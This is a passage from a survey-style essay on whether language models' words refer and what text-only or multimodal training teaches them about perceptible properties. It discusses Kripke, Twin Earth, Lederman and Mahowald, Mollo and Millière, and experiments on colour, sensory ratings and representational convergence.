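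It is harder to say what inheriting a reference requires. Ostertag notes that Kripke asked for more than a causal chain. At each link, the person who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. In Kripke's example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark breaks the chain. If a model cannot have such intentions, its use of "Peano" is not a link in the chain.

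Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this. They reject the idea that a speaker must intend to pick out whoever fits their beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. They find it more plausible that a speaker must implicitly intend to use the word as the community does. Small children seem to have this intention without being able to explain it. Ants don't have it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do. Ostertag doubts that models could have such intentions, and he doubts that a word can refer without its speaker deferring to other users of the word. He accepts that if either were possible, nothing in principle would stop a model's output from referring.

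Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already proposed relaxing the conditions. Their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* defends the claim that AI systems' words refer, but holds that standard externalist theories don't apply to AI because of "crippling anthropocentric biases". Philosophers wrote those theories with human speakers in mind, so the theories may require things, such as conscious intentions, that are only how humans happen to refer. Cappelen and Dever therefore look for a more general account of how a word's history fixes its reference, which would include humans as one case. If the conditions are relaxed too far, almost anything will count as referring, so the new conditions must still exclude cases like the ants.

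Others are similarly divided. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025), uses Kripke's theory to argue that models can use names and kind terms with their ordinary reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but accepts that its output can be true or false. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, distinguishes meaning that comes from a producer's beliefs and intentions from meaning that comes from the language used. Human speech has both kinds, but a model's output has only the second. This distinction fits the chatbot's sentence about Bologna well, because the sentence's meaning in English makes it false whether or not the model intended anything.

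### Words or people

Baggio and Murphy reject externalism itself. As internalists, they explain meaning by what goes on in the minds and brains of language users. In their view, words are instructions to a person's systems for thinking and planning, and two people can communicate because their mental models of the world overlap enough, without any direct link between words and things. They repeat the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1950 point that people, rather than words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same marks to interpret. The difference is that the reader suspects Luke meant something by them.

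They also object that externalism covers too few words. "Peano" and "water" may trace back to a man and a liquid, but "democracy" and "love" trace back to concepts that organize many kinds of information. Other words need a speaker with a location and a point of view. When a model outputs "here", it isn't clear what place the word could refer to, and a model has no obvious "us" and "them". This is a fair objection to the scope of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, which discusses only names and kind terms, although those include most words for physical things and materials.

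Baggio and Murphy's objection about tokens is weaker. They point out that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and that such fragments have no history of use. But the light and dark patches a photocopier works with have no history of use either, and the words on the copy still refer to things.

Baggio and Murphy deny that a model or its words can refer, but they suggest that its output can still be *about* something. A model's summary of physics papers is about electrons, because the same sentences would be about electrons if a person had written them. Readers can therefore call the summary true or false, which was the practical reason for caring about reference. The two sides then agree that a sentence such as "Peano taught in Bologna" is about Peano and is false, and they disagree mainly about whether to call its connection to Peano reference.

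### Libraries and photocopiers

A photocopy can have meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing, and this may offer a way around the dispute over intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology that, like libraries and printing presses, passes on what people have said without having thoughts of its own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether this comparison can explain how a model's output comes to mean anything.

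They distinguish basic from derivative reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic reference, which they define as requiring a writer with beliefs, desires and intentions. In a printed copy of the biography, the same word refers derivatively, because it has the right causal connection to what the biographer wrote. No one has to supervise the copying, so if a page blew into a faulty photocopier and was copied by accident, "Shakespeare" on those copies would still refer to the poet.

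A model mostly produces new sentences, however, so it can't simply be copying them. Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs. One program picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word it prints refers, like a photocopied word. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words don't form a meaningful sentence, because they are in that order only by chance. Another program takes a real sentence and replaces each name with a different one. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The program has copied the name from one place and the sentence structure from another.

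They think language models resemble the program that swaps names. A model takes its words from human text, and whether its output makes sense depends on whether that text did, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Its new sentences therefore get both their words and their coherence from people, and they are meaningful even if the model has no thoughts. On this account, the word "Peano" in a chatbot's output refers to Peano even though the model itself refers to nobody, and Kripke's requirement of an intention at every link applies only to speakers.

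### New names

Inheritance from earlier uses cannot explain how a newly invented name refers. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet in favour of the third estate (the French commoners), belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take "Marion Starlight" to refer to Maximilien Robespierre, although it is very unlikely that any text in the training data had called him that.

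In Lederman and Mahowald's stronger example, both the name and the thing it names are new. A model draws a picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and uses those names to describe the picture. It might draw a ship, call the bent mast "Orlo" and add a flag to the top of Orlo. Nobody could have named that mast before the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to succeed at this but did not establish how reliably they do. Current models do something similar whenever they write a new function, name it and use the name elsewhere in the program.

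A defender of the library comparison could look for a human intention somewhere else in the process. Lederman and Mahowald examine four possibilities.

- **The people who rated the model's answers in post-training.** Lederman and Mahowald suspect that models without this training can also introduce new names well enough.
- **The designers.** A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended every reading to stand for a temperature. But if one team built a network as a chatbot and another built the same network to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.
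- **The user.** Perhaps the person who typed the request intended the new name to refer to whoever the description fits. But a random process could produce the same request, and the answer would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** Cappelen and Dever suggest that words can have meaning because of how readers would understand them. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising of the four, but it does not yet explain why a sentence that the wind happens to write in sand means nothing, since readers would understand it equally well.

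Lederman and Mahowald prefer the simpler explanation that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, though one could also deny that the name refers to anyone. Their explanation would also predict how GPT-4 would answer further questions about Marion Starlight. According to interpretationism, a philosophical theory, something has beliefs, desires and intentions just when assuming that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore count new names as some evidence that models have intentions. If models do have intentions, Ostertag's main doubt about Kripke's chain is much weaker.

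The description of Marion Starlight doesn't quite single out Robespierre. Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and were guillotined on the same day as Robespierre, and the pamphlet sounds more like the work of Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, who lived until 1836. So if the name refers to Robespierre, something besides the description must make it do so. GPT-4 may have settled on Robespierre before it wrote the first clue, or it may have produced plausible clues without settling on anyone. Researchers could test this by stopping the description at different points and asking many times who Marion Starlight is. If the answer were always Robespierre, even when the clues so far also fitted Saint-Just, the case that GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre would be much stronger.

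### Information and selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version 2026), Mollo and Millière start from a network's internal states instead of its words. They argue that an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long, indirect chain. It must also have persisted under selection, by evolution, learning or training, because it carried that information.

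The selection condition separates representation from correlation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but trees don't have rings because the rings record age, so a misleading ring isn't a misrepresentation. Some brain cells respond to edges in what an animal sees, and evolution kept them because detecting edges helped animals survive. Their function is to detect edges, so if one responds when no edge is there, it misrepresents the scene. Mollo and Millière want an account that allows for such errors. They think Harnad's sensory connections don't provide one, because connecting a word to a stored image only links two internal representations and doesn't explain how the image comes to stand for anything.

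Text-trained models can meet the information condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the text were dealing with the world. Mollo and Millière consider post-training the clearest case of meeting the selection condition. When developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, success depends on the facts, and training strengthens the internal states that help the model succeed, which gives those states the function of tracking facts. A state can refer in this way even if the model is often wrong, just as an animal's alarm can stand for a predator even if most alarms are false.

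They are more cautious about prediction alone. Training rewards a match with recorded text, so the standard of success is within language. But in some limited domains, a network can match the text only by tracking what produced it. Their main example is the Othello network, where training preserved an internal representation of the board because it improved the network's predictions. They also suggest that examples in a user's prompt can set a standard of success that depends on the world, though only while the prompt is in use.

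This oversimplifies post-training, because people who rate answers reward what they believe to be true. If every rater thought that Peano had proved the incompleteness theorem, training would favour states that track the raters' opinion. Those states might still refer to Peano, but it would be harder to say that training selected them for carrying information about him. This is less of a problem when a program can check the answer, as in some reinforcement learning.

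Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of the paper, asked how models differ from a PID controller, a simple device that might keep an oven at a set temperature. People also tune its internal states to guide successful behaviour. Mollo and Millière can perhaps accept that such a device crudely represents temperature, because they don't think representing something requires a mind, understanding or consciousness. Accepting this would make representing something a very modest achievement.

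On Mollo and Millière's account, a model trained only on text can meet both conditions for reference, so images and bodies are not necessary. They are not sufficient either, because a network that receives pixels may have learned only to track patterns of pixels. Similarly, if engineers connect a trained language model to a robot but never adjust the model based on whether the robot succeeds, the model's states refer to no more than they did before. Mollo and Millière contrast this with recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement. This training keeps some states because they help the robot act successfully on real objects.

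They add that what a model's states represent may not match human concepts. For example, a state might track something that is useful for predicting text about liquids but isn't water or anything else people have a word for.

### Two identical models

Twin Earth shows how much these theories differ about the same network. Suppose that in 1750 Earth and Twin Earth are alike except for the liquid called "water", which no one has analysed yet, and their libraries contain exactly the same text. Someone on each planet trains a network on that planet's text, using the same design, starting parameters and order of documents. The calculations are identical, so the finished models have identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given the same prompt, both output "The kettle is full of water".

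| Account | Earth model's "water" | Twin Earth model's "water" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen, if models belong to speech communities | H₂O | XYZ |
| Kripke's chain, if models cannot intend to keep a reference | No referent | No referent |
| Lederman and Mahowald's derivative reference | H₂O | XYZ |
| Mollo and Millière, prediction training only | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Mollo and Millière, after post-training for accuracy on each planet | H₂O | XYZ |
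| Baggio and Murphy | No referent | No referent |

The comparison holds after post-training only if the raters on both planets give the same ratings, so that the models' weights stay identical. Harnad would say that neither model's word is grounded. On Piantadosi and Hill's account, the word has the same conceptual role in both models, so most of its meaning is the same whatever it refers to.

If an account gives the two words different referents, nothing inside the models corresponds to the difference. Users couldn't discover by asking questions that somebody had swapped the two files. It's also unclear what the swapped models' words would refer to. The Earth model learned "water" from people who used it for H₂O, but its new users on Twin Earth type a word with a different history in their prompts. The model may be copying the word from its training text or from the prompt.

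Suppose a user on each planet asks what gases appear when an electric current passes through water. The correct answer on Earth is hydrogen and oxygen. If XYZ contains neither, the correct answer on Twin Earth is different. Both models give the same reply, so at least one of them is wrong. The history that determines what "water" refers to on each planet has given neither model any information about what that liquid is made of. In the same way, Luke can refer to Peano even though his only belief about him is false.

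The models may still have learned a great deal about what the two liquids have in common. Both libraries contain reports that water puts out fires, freezes in winter and makes iron rust. The models can learn this from those reports, and would learn just as much if Kripke were right about intentions and the models' words referred to nothing.

Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. If, by an enormous coincidence, the trails reproduced the Earth library, training on their transcriptions could yield a third model with the same weights. On the accounts that rely on history, its "water" would refer to nothing, although it would answer every question exactly as the other two do. Its answers would be correct only by luck, because the ants would have left the same trails if water had been flammable. The Earth model's answers would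 not be luck in that sense, since people wrote in its library that water puts out fires because they had seen it happen.

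## What text-only training teaches about perceptible properties

The library from which the Earth model learned about water also describes how things look, sound, smell and feel. It contains statements that orange lies between red and yellow, that a violin plays higher than a cello and that silk is smoother than wool. Someone who knew thousands of these relations might still be unable to pick an orange scarf out of a pile, and might have no idea what orange looks like.

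A model can learn relations between properties by reading, because people can put them into words. Picking out an orange scarf requires connecting the word "orange" to the light that comes off the scarf, and a model that accepts only text has no input that could provide this connection. Knowing what orange looks like, in the sense of experiencing it, raises questions about consciousness that no test of performance can settle. Experiments on language models mostly test relations, though a few test whether a system that has already learned the relations can easily learn to pick things out.

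### Structure without labels

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that perception tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave almost nothing to know, and Russell conceded the point. Suppose somebody knows only that three things stand in some relation with the same pattern as "orange is between red and yellow". Any three spoons can be paired with red, orange and yellow, and we can define a relation that holds among the spoons whenever betweenness holds among the colours paired with them. The spoons then have the same structure as the colours. The same construction works for any structure and any collection with enough members, so knowing that some relation has a given structure amounts to little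 more than knowing how many things there are.

Newman's objection relies on allowing any relation, including one invented for the purpose. If the relation has to be how similar two things look to the human eye, the spoons no longer qualify. That doesn't obviously help a model that has only text, since "looks similar to" is one more string of words, and Harnad's dictionary problem returns. But if we have a second set of items with similarities of their own, such as a vision network's responses to coloured cards, we can count the ways the words fit onto them.

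A relabelling f preserves the structure of a set of colours if it leaves every distance between them unchanged:

d(f(a), f(b)) = d(a, b) for all colours a and b

Suppose the six hues of a painter's wheel (red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple) were evenly spaced, and we knew only the distances between them around the wheel. We could then reassign the colour names in twelve ways without changing any distance, compared with eight for the compass directions. Six of the twelve are rotations, including the one that changes nothing, and six are mirror images. The inverted spectrum is a version of this problem about experience. John Locke suggested in 1690 that a violet might produce in one man's mind what a marigold produces in another's. The two men would use every colour word alike and never discover the difference.

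Real colours are less symmetrical than the colour wheel. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so a mirror image that swaps them contradicts what people write about lightness. Swapping "light" and "dark" as well would roughly restore the fit but create other mismatches. Dark orange looks like a distinct colour and has its own name, brown, whereas its counterpart after the swap, light purple, just looks like a pale purple. The more of these irregularities a text records, the fewer ways there are to match its words to colours.

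A few labelled examples could remove any remaining ambiguity. Once red is identified on the evenly spaced wheel, the only possible wrong arrangement is the mirror image, which swaps orange with purple and yellow with blue. A second example rules out the mirror image unless the example is green, which stays in the same place in both arrangements. Locke's question would remain open, as it does for people with normal sight.

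### What a few labels add

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this idea on GPT-3 in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). According to *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3 received partial information about the compass directions in an imaginary world and could then identify south, even when all the directions had been rotated. Rotation changes where each word points but keeps north opposite south, so what the model had learned from ordinary text still applied. However, these worlds were written out as text, so GPT-3 never had to recognize anything in a picture.

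Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues took a small language model trained only on text and a vision network trained only on images, froze both, and trained a connecting network to turn the vision network's output into input for the language model. The training questions asked about 1,216 specific categories, such as "Is there a parrot in this image?" In the strictest version, no training picture was identified as showing a broader category such as "bird". The combined system still did better than chance at detecting birds in new pictures. When an untrained language model replaced the trained one, the system stayed close to chance, so the knowledge that parrots are birds had come from text.

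The researchers then shuffled the labels within categories, so that "crow" went with pictures of penguins and "cardinal" with pictures of eagles, and the system did about as well as before. When they shuffled the labels across categories, so that "crow" went with kayaks and "cardinal" with hummus, performance on the broader categories fell to chance. The system evidently relied on the things that text groups together also looking alike, and not just on a rule that anything called a crow is a bird.

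A smaller experiment swapped the labels of whole categories, so that the names of birds went with pictures of school supplies and vice versa. The score on broader categories was 51.5 with the swapped labels and 57.5 with the correct ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chance was 34.7. This is close to what one would expect from Newman's argument. As long as the groupings stay intact, swapping the labels of whole categories has little effect on performance, and only the labelled examples determine whether "bird" is matched with birds or with school supplies.

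### Colours, sounds and tastes

The first clear evidence that text carries perceptual structure came from a study of colour words. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between representations of colour words in text-trained models such as BERT with the distances between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

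Marjieh and colleagues extended this to six kinds of sensory judgment in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, consonants, tastes and timbres, all described in text. The ratings correlated with people's in every case. The researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, in which notes an octave apart lie close together, from GPT-4's answers. Both figures appear in many textbooks, though, so a model could have learned some of this structure from explicit descriptions instead of inferring it from how people talk about colours and notes.

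### Ratings of 4,442 words

The most thorough comparison between models and people covers ordinary vocabulary. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of human word ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales that include how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine the things they describe are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses (the five familiar ones and sensations from inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body. About 4,400 words appear in both.

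The researchers gave four models nearly the same instructions as the human raters. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. The only change was to ask how much "human beings" experience a flower by smelling it, because the models kept generating objections that they had no body.

On most of the Glasgow scales, the models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at above 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. For pleasantness, the correlation was 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. Correlations were significantly lower on the sensory and motor scales, though GPT-4's were still 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions.

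People also disagree with one another, so Xu, Peng and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Learned from | Non-sensorimotor scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Motor scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
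| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This standard is less demanding than it sounds. A model that always gave the crowd's average rating would agree with individuals better than they agree with each other, because averaging removes personal quirks. The text-only models still did not meet the standard on any sensory or motor scale.

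A further analysis combined the scales within each domain and compared the distances between words. "Pasta", for example, should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". For the two GPT models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor domain, but about 0.21 lower in the motor domain. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower in both the sensory and motor domains. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

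GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision, including touch and ease of imagining. Differences in how closely the scales relate to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. This fits the idea that pictures supply what text lacks, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Xu, Peng and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text without images, did about as well as GPT-4, so much of GPT-4's advantage may have come from something other than pictures.

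The Lancaster question is also rather indirect, because it asks how much people experience a flower by smell, not what the flower smells like. A model could get every rating right without knowing what the flower smells like, or it could know a great deal about smells and still get ratings wrong because it uses the scale differently from people. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a little extra training on human ratings of 2,358 English words. The similarity between its ratings and people's on an evaluation set of 1,572 words rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

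The model may have learned new facts about the senses from the ratings, or it may have learned how to express what it already represented. Two of Wu and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, at least in part. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58. It also raised the model's similarity to people on motor features from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the ratings covered only the senses. But training on questions and answers about the senses barely improved the model's ratings, so the gain depended heavily on practising the same kind of task.

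### Adding pictures to the same model

Comparing a text-only model with a version of the same model that has had further training on images shows more cleanly what pictures contribute. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, as part of a test of 30 models. They wrote 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as which fruit has the roughest skin and whether frying or steaming fish is louder. In each of four matched pairs, the version with image training scored higher, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average. In a separate test of whether models place a sensory word nearer to its synonym than to its opposite, the versions with image training did no better overall.

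All the models, including those trained on images, did worse on the visual questions than on the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, answered 92% of the non-visual questions correctly, compared with 88% for people. No model scored above about 61% on the visual questions, while people scored 85%. Many of these questions required imagining a shape being turned or cut. When asked which way the lower half of a 3 opens after a horizontal cut, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "up" instead of "left".

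The low visual scores partly reflect difficulty with spatial reasoning, which knowing more about how things look would not necessarily fix. Yang and colleagues also point out that these models had learned mostly from captioned still images, which don't show objects rotating. Their result therefore shows that this kind of image training adds little to a model's ability to describe sensory properties. Other kinds, such as training on video, might add more.

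### Knowledge that appears only on request

Rating scales specify which property a model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared ratings with a freer task in which people or models list whatever comes to mind for an abstract word such as "justice". They sorted the responses into sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social content, and verbal association, then compared how often each kind came up for each of 293 nouns.

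None of the 21 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, correlated with people above 0.38, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings, and larger models did no better. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

When the researchers asked the same models to rate nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, touch and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. For the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. They could report much of this information when asked for it, but did not produce it on their own as people do. Sensory ratings were weakest and remained well below the human level.

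Part of the difference may come from post-training, which teaches a chatbot to give tidy, informative answers. Chlapanis and colleagues found that base models' answers were moderately closer to people's but still leaned the same way. The test also covered only abstract words, so it gives little evidence about whether a model asked to describe a lemon would mention that it is sour.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found another case in which a request brings out sensory information. They gave picture captions to Qwen3 models, which had learned from text alone, and asked them to imagine seeing what the caption described. The models then wrote a continuation. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a model without this instruction wrote about where the dish comes from, and its internal representation of the caption was close to its representations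 of captions about a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, it wrote about fried rice, omelette and shrimp, and the representation was close to those for other foods. A vision network trained only on images also grouped the photograph of the dish with food.

Across 1,024 captions of pictures, an instruction to see brought the language model's groupings of the captions closer to a vision network's groupings of the pictures. Across 975 captions of sound recordings, an instruction to hear brought its groupings closer to those of a network trained on sounds. Removing the sensory words from the model's continuations reduced the effect. Adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the details had to suit the scene. In a test with yes-or-no questions about pictures that the model knew only from captions, a similar instruction raised accuracy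 from 64.8% to 67.1%. None of this requires perception, because the model recalled from text what the things in a caption usually look or sound like, and its representation of the caption changed to include that description.

### Do text and image models converge?

Wang and colleagues took their method of comparing networks from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, because text and images are both products of the same world. The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Texts and pictures correspond to the shadows, and a good enough learner would work out what casts them.

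The test requires pictures with captions. For each pair, one lists the k pictures that a vision network places nearest to the picture and the k captions that a language model places nearest to the caption, and counts how many pairs are on both lists:

score = (1/n) × Σ |Nₖ(pictureᵢ) ∩ Nₖ(captionᵢ)| / k

Here n is the number of pairs, Nₖ is a list of the k nearest neighbours, and the vertical bars give the number of pairs that the two lists share. With 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and k set to 10, Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision networks, even though no one had trained them to agree.

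The agreement was modest, however. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with one language model and one vision network and got 0.135, meaning that the two lists of ten shared between one and two pairs on average. Chance would give about 0.01. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. A small collection may contain only a few vehicles besides the car in a given photograph, so both networks' lists include them. In a large collection, the vision network's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Scores between two vision networks, or between two language models, stayed at 0.35 or more in the larger collections.

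When k grew with the collection, so that each list held the nearest 1% of items, agreement between text and images stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that the difference doesn't come simply from captions leaving things out.

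Other critics questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can seem more alike by chance. Representations with more dimensions raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly. Gröger and colleagues measured these effects by shuffling which captions went with which pictures, then corrected for them. The trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared, but the agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) treats overall geometry as still an open question, because a trend in the same direction remains after the correction when the data are prepared in the original way.

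It is also uncertain whether agreement still grows as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of the levelling off to the short, noisy captions on Wikipedia. With detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose, language models that scored better on a test of general knowledge again agreed more with vision networks (a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models). The best pairings had agreement scores above 0.3, well below the score of about 0.5 for two networks trained on the same kind of data.

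Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether the shared structure is enough to transfer a word from one network to another. In each network, they found the change in internal state that most increases the tendency to output a given word. They then calculated the rotation that best aligned these changes in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, with those in a vision-language model, using 1,446 words that did not include "dog" or "elephant". When they subtracted Llama's change for "dog" from its change for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to the vision-language model's representation of a photograph of a dog, the model reported an elephant.

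The vision-language model had trained on pictures with text, so it could have picked up the structure of language directly. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text. A rotation calculated from about 585 category names also worked for categories left out of the calculation, scoring the intended object above almost all others. But the classifiers had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories chosen by people, so they already shared a division of the world into named kinds.

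This is the colour-wheel argument on a much larger scale. A wheel has two dimensions, so two well-chosen examples fix its orientation. These networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and an exact fit needs roughly as many examples as there are dimensions in use. A text-trained model's structure can therefore replace much visual learning, but a few hundred labels are still needed. The success is also in telling apart broad categories such as elephants and dogs, where Koepke and colleagues found the best agreement. It doesn't show that text conveys how one elephant looks different from another.

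### People born blind

People born blind mostly agree with sighted people about what animals look like, except for colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny investigated why in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019) by asking 20 people born blind to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour.

The pattern of answers suggested that blind participants mostly inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, rather than remembering what sighted people had told them. Someone who knows that bats are mammals that fly can conclude that they have fur and wings. This works poorly for colour, because someone who knows that an animal is a bear still can't tell whether it is white, brown or black. The difficulty with colour probably doesn't arise because sighted people say little about it, since sighted participants found it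 the easiest feature to describe. The vision-language system that recognized birds without having been given a picture labelled "bird" also relied on knowledge of kinds.

The difficulty was in knowing which animals have which colours, and it didn't extend to every aspect of colour. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. They can know that orange is between red and yellow without knowing that a particular animal is orange.

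Yang and colleagues note that blind people can also touch and hear. A blind child who has handled a cat and a toy elephant knows first-hand about fur, legs and relative size, and can use that knowledge to understand a description of a giraffe. A text-only model has no such experience.

Models have the advantage of reading far more than people do. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Colour is the closest comparison, and the largest models Liu and colleagues tested usually gave an object's typical colour. These models had read so many descriptions that they had less need to infer an animal's colour from its kind.

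## What predicting images and video adds

A text-only model can learn that polar bears are white only because people have written it down. A model trained on images and video can learn from recordings of the bears, without relying on a writer's choice of words. How much this helps it learn about a property depends on how much of that property the recordings capture.

### What a clip contains

A clip of two colliding balls shows their shapes and movements directly. It doesn't show their masses, but it contains evidence about them. If the balls meet head-on and nothing else pushes them, their total momentum stays the same, so:

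m₁(v₁ − v₁′) = m₂(v₂′ − v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, v₁ and v₂ are their velocities before the collision, and v₁′ and v₂′ are their velocities after it. Suppose a ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a resting ball, slows to 1 metre per second and sends the other off at 4 metres per second. The first ball lost 2 metres per second and the second gained 4, so the first is twice as heavy as the second.

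The mass ratio is a hidden state, like the rain in the diary. If the balls later bounce back and collide again, a model that has inferred the ratio can predict that collision better. But balls of 2 kilograms and 1 kilogram would move exactly like balls of 200 grams and 100 grams, so the clip is not enough to determine the masses themselves.

| Property | What a clip shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
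| Shape | The side facing the camera | The far side, unless the thing or the camera turns |
| Motion | Changes of position between frames | The true speed, if nothing in view gives the scale |
| Mass | The ratio of two masses, after a collision | The masses themselves |
| Temperature | Ice, melting, a red glow | Most differences in between |
| Taste and smell | Whatever usually goes with a certain look | Any difference between things that look the same |

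*FoodSense* (Ishraq, Aarushi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can judge taste and smell from pictures. In the study, 8,382 people looked at photographs of food and rated how good each item would probably taste, smell, feel and sound. Individual raters agreed little with one another, but the average of about 21 ratings per photograph was fairly reliable. The predictions of a model trained on these ratings correlated with the averages at 0.37 across the four senses. The other models tested, without this training, scored between 0.08 and 0.25.

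Nobody in the study tasted anything, so the ratings record what people expect from a photograph, and the models predicted even those expectations poorly. Ishraq and colleagues also cite research that compared ordinary colour photographs with images covering many more wavelengths and found the ordinary ones insufficient for predicting sweetness. Salted and unsalted soup can produce the same photograph. The data-processing inequality then rules out telling them apart from the picture alone, but a recipe can show whether the soup contains salt.

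### One network for text and video

Many multimodal systems start from a finished language model and learn about pictures afterwards, which makes it hard to tell what each kind of data contributed. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained networks on text and visual data together from the start. Text tokens had the usual loss. For an image or a video frame, a fixed vision network called an encoder first produced lists of numbers describing its patches. The model then learned to predict these lists by diffusion, given the text and frames that came before. The total loss was a weighted sum:

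loss = token loss + 3 × diffusion loss

The training was not entirely from scratch, because the default encoder had already learned from captioned pictures.

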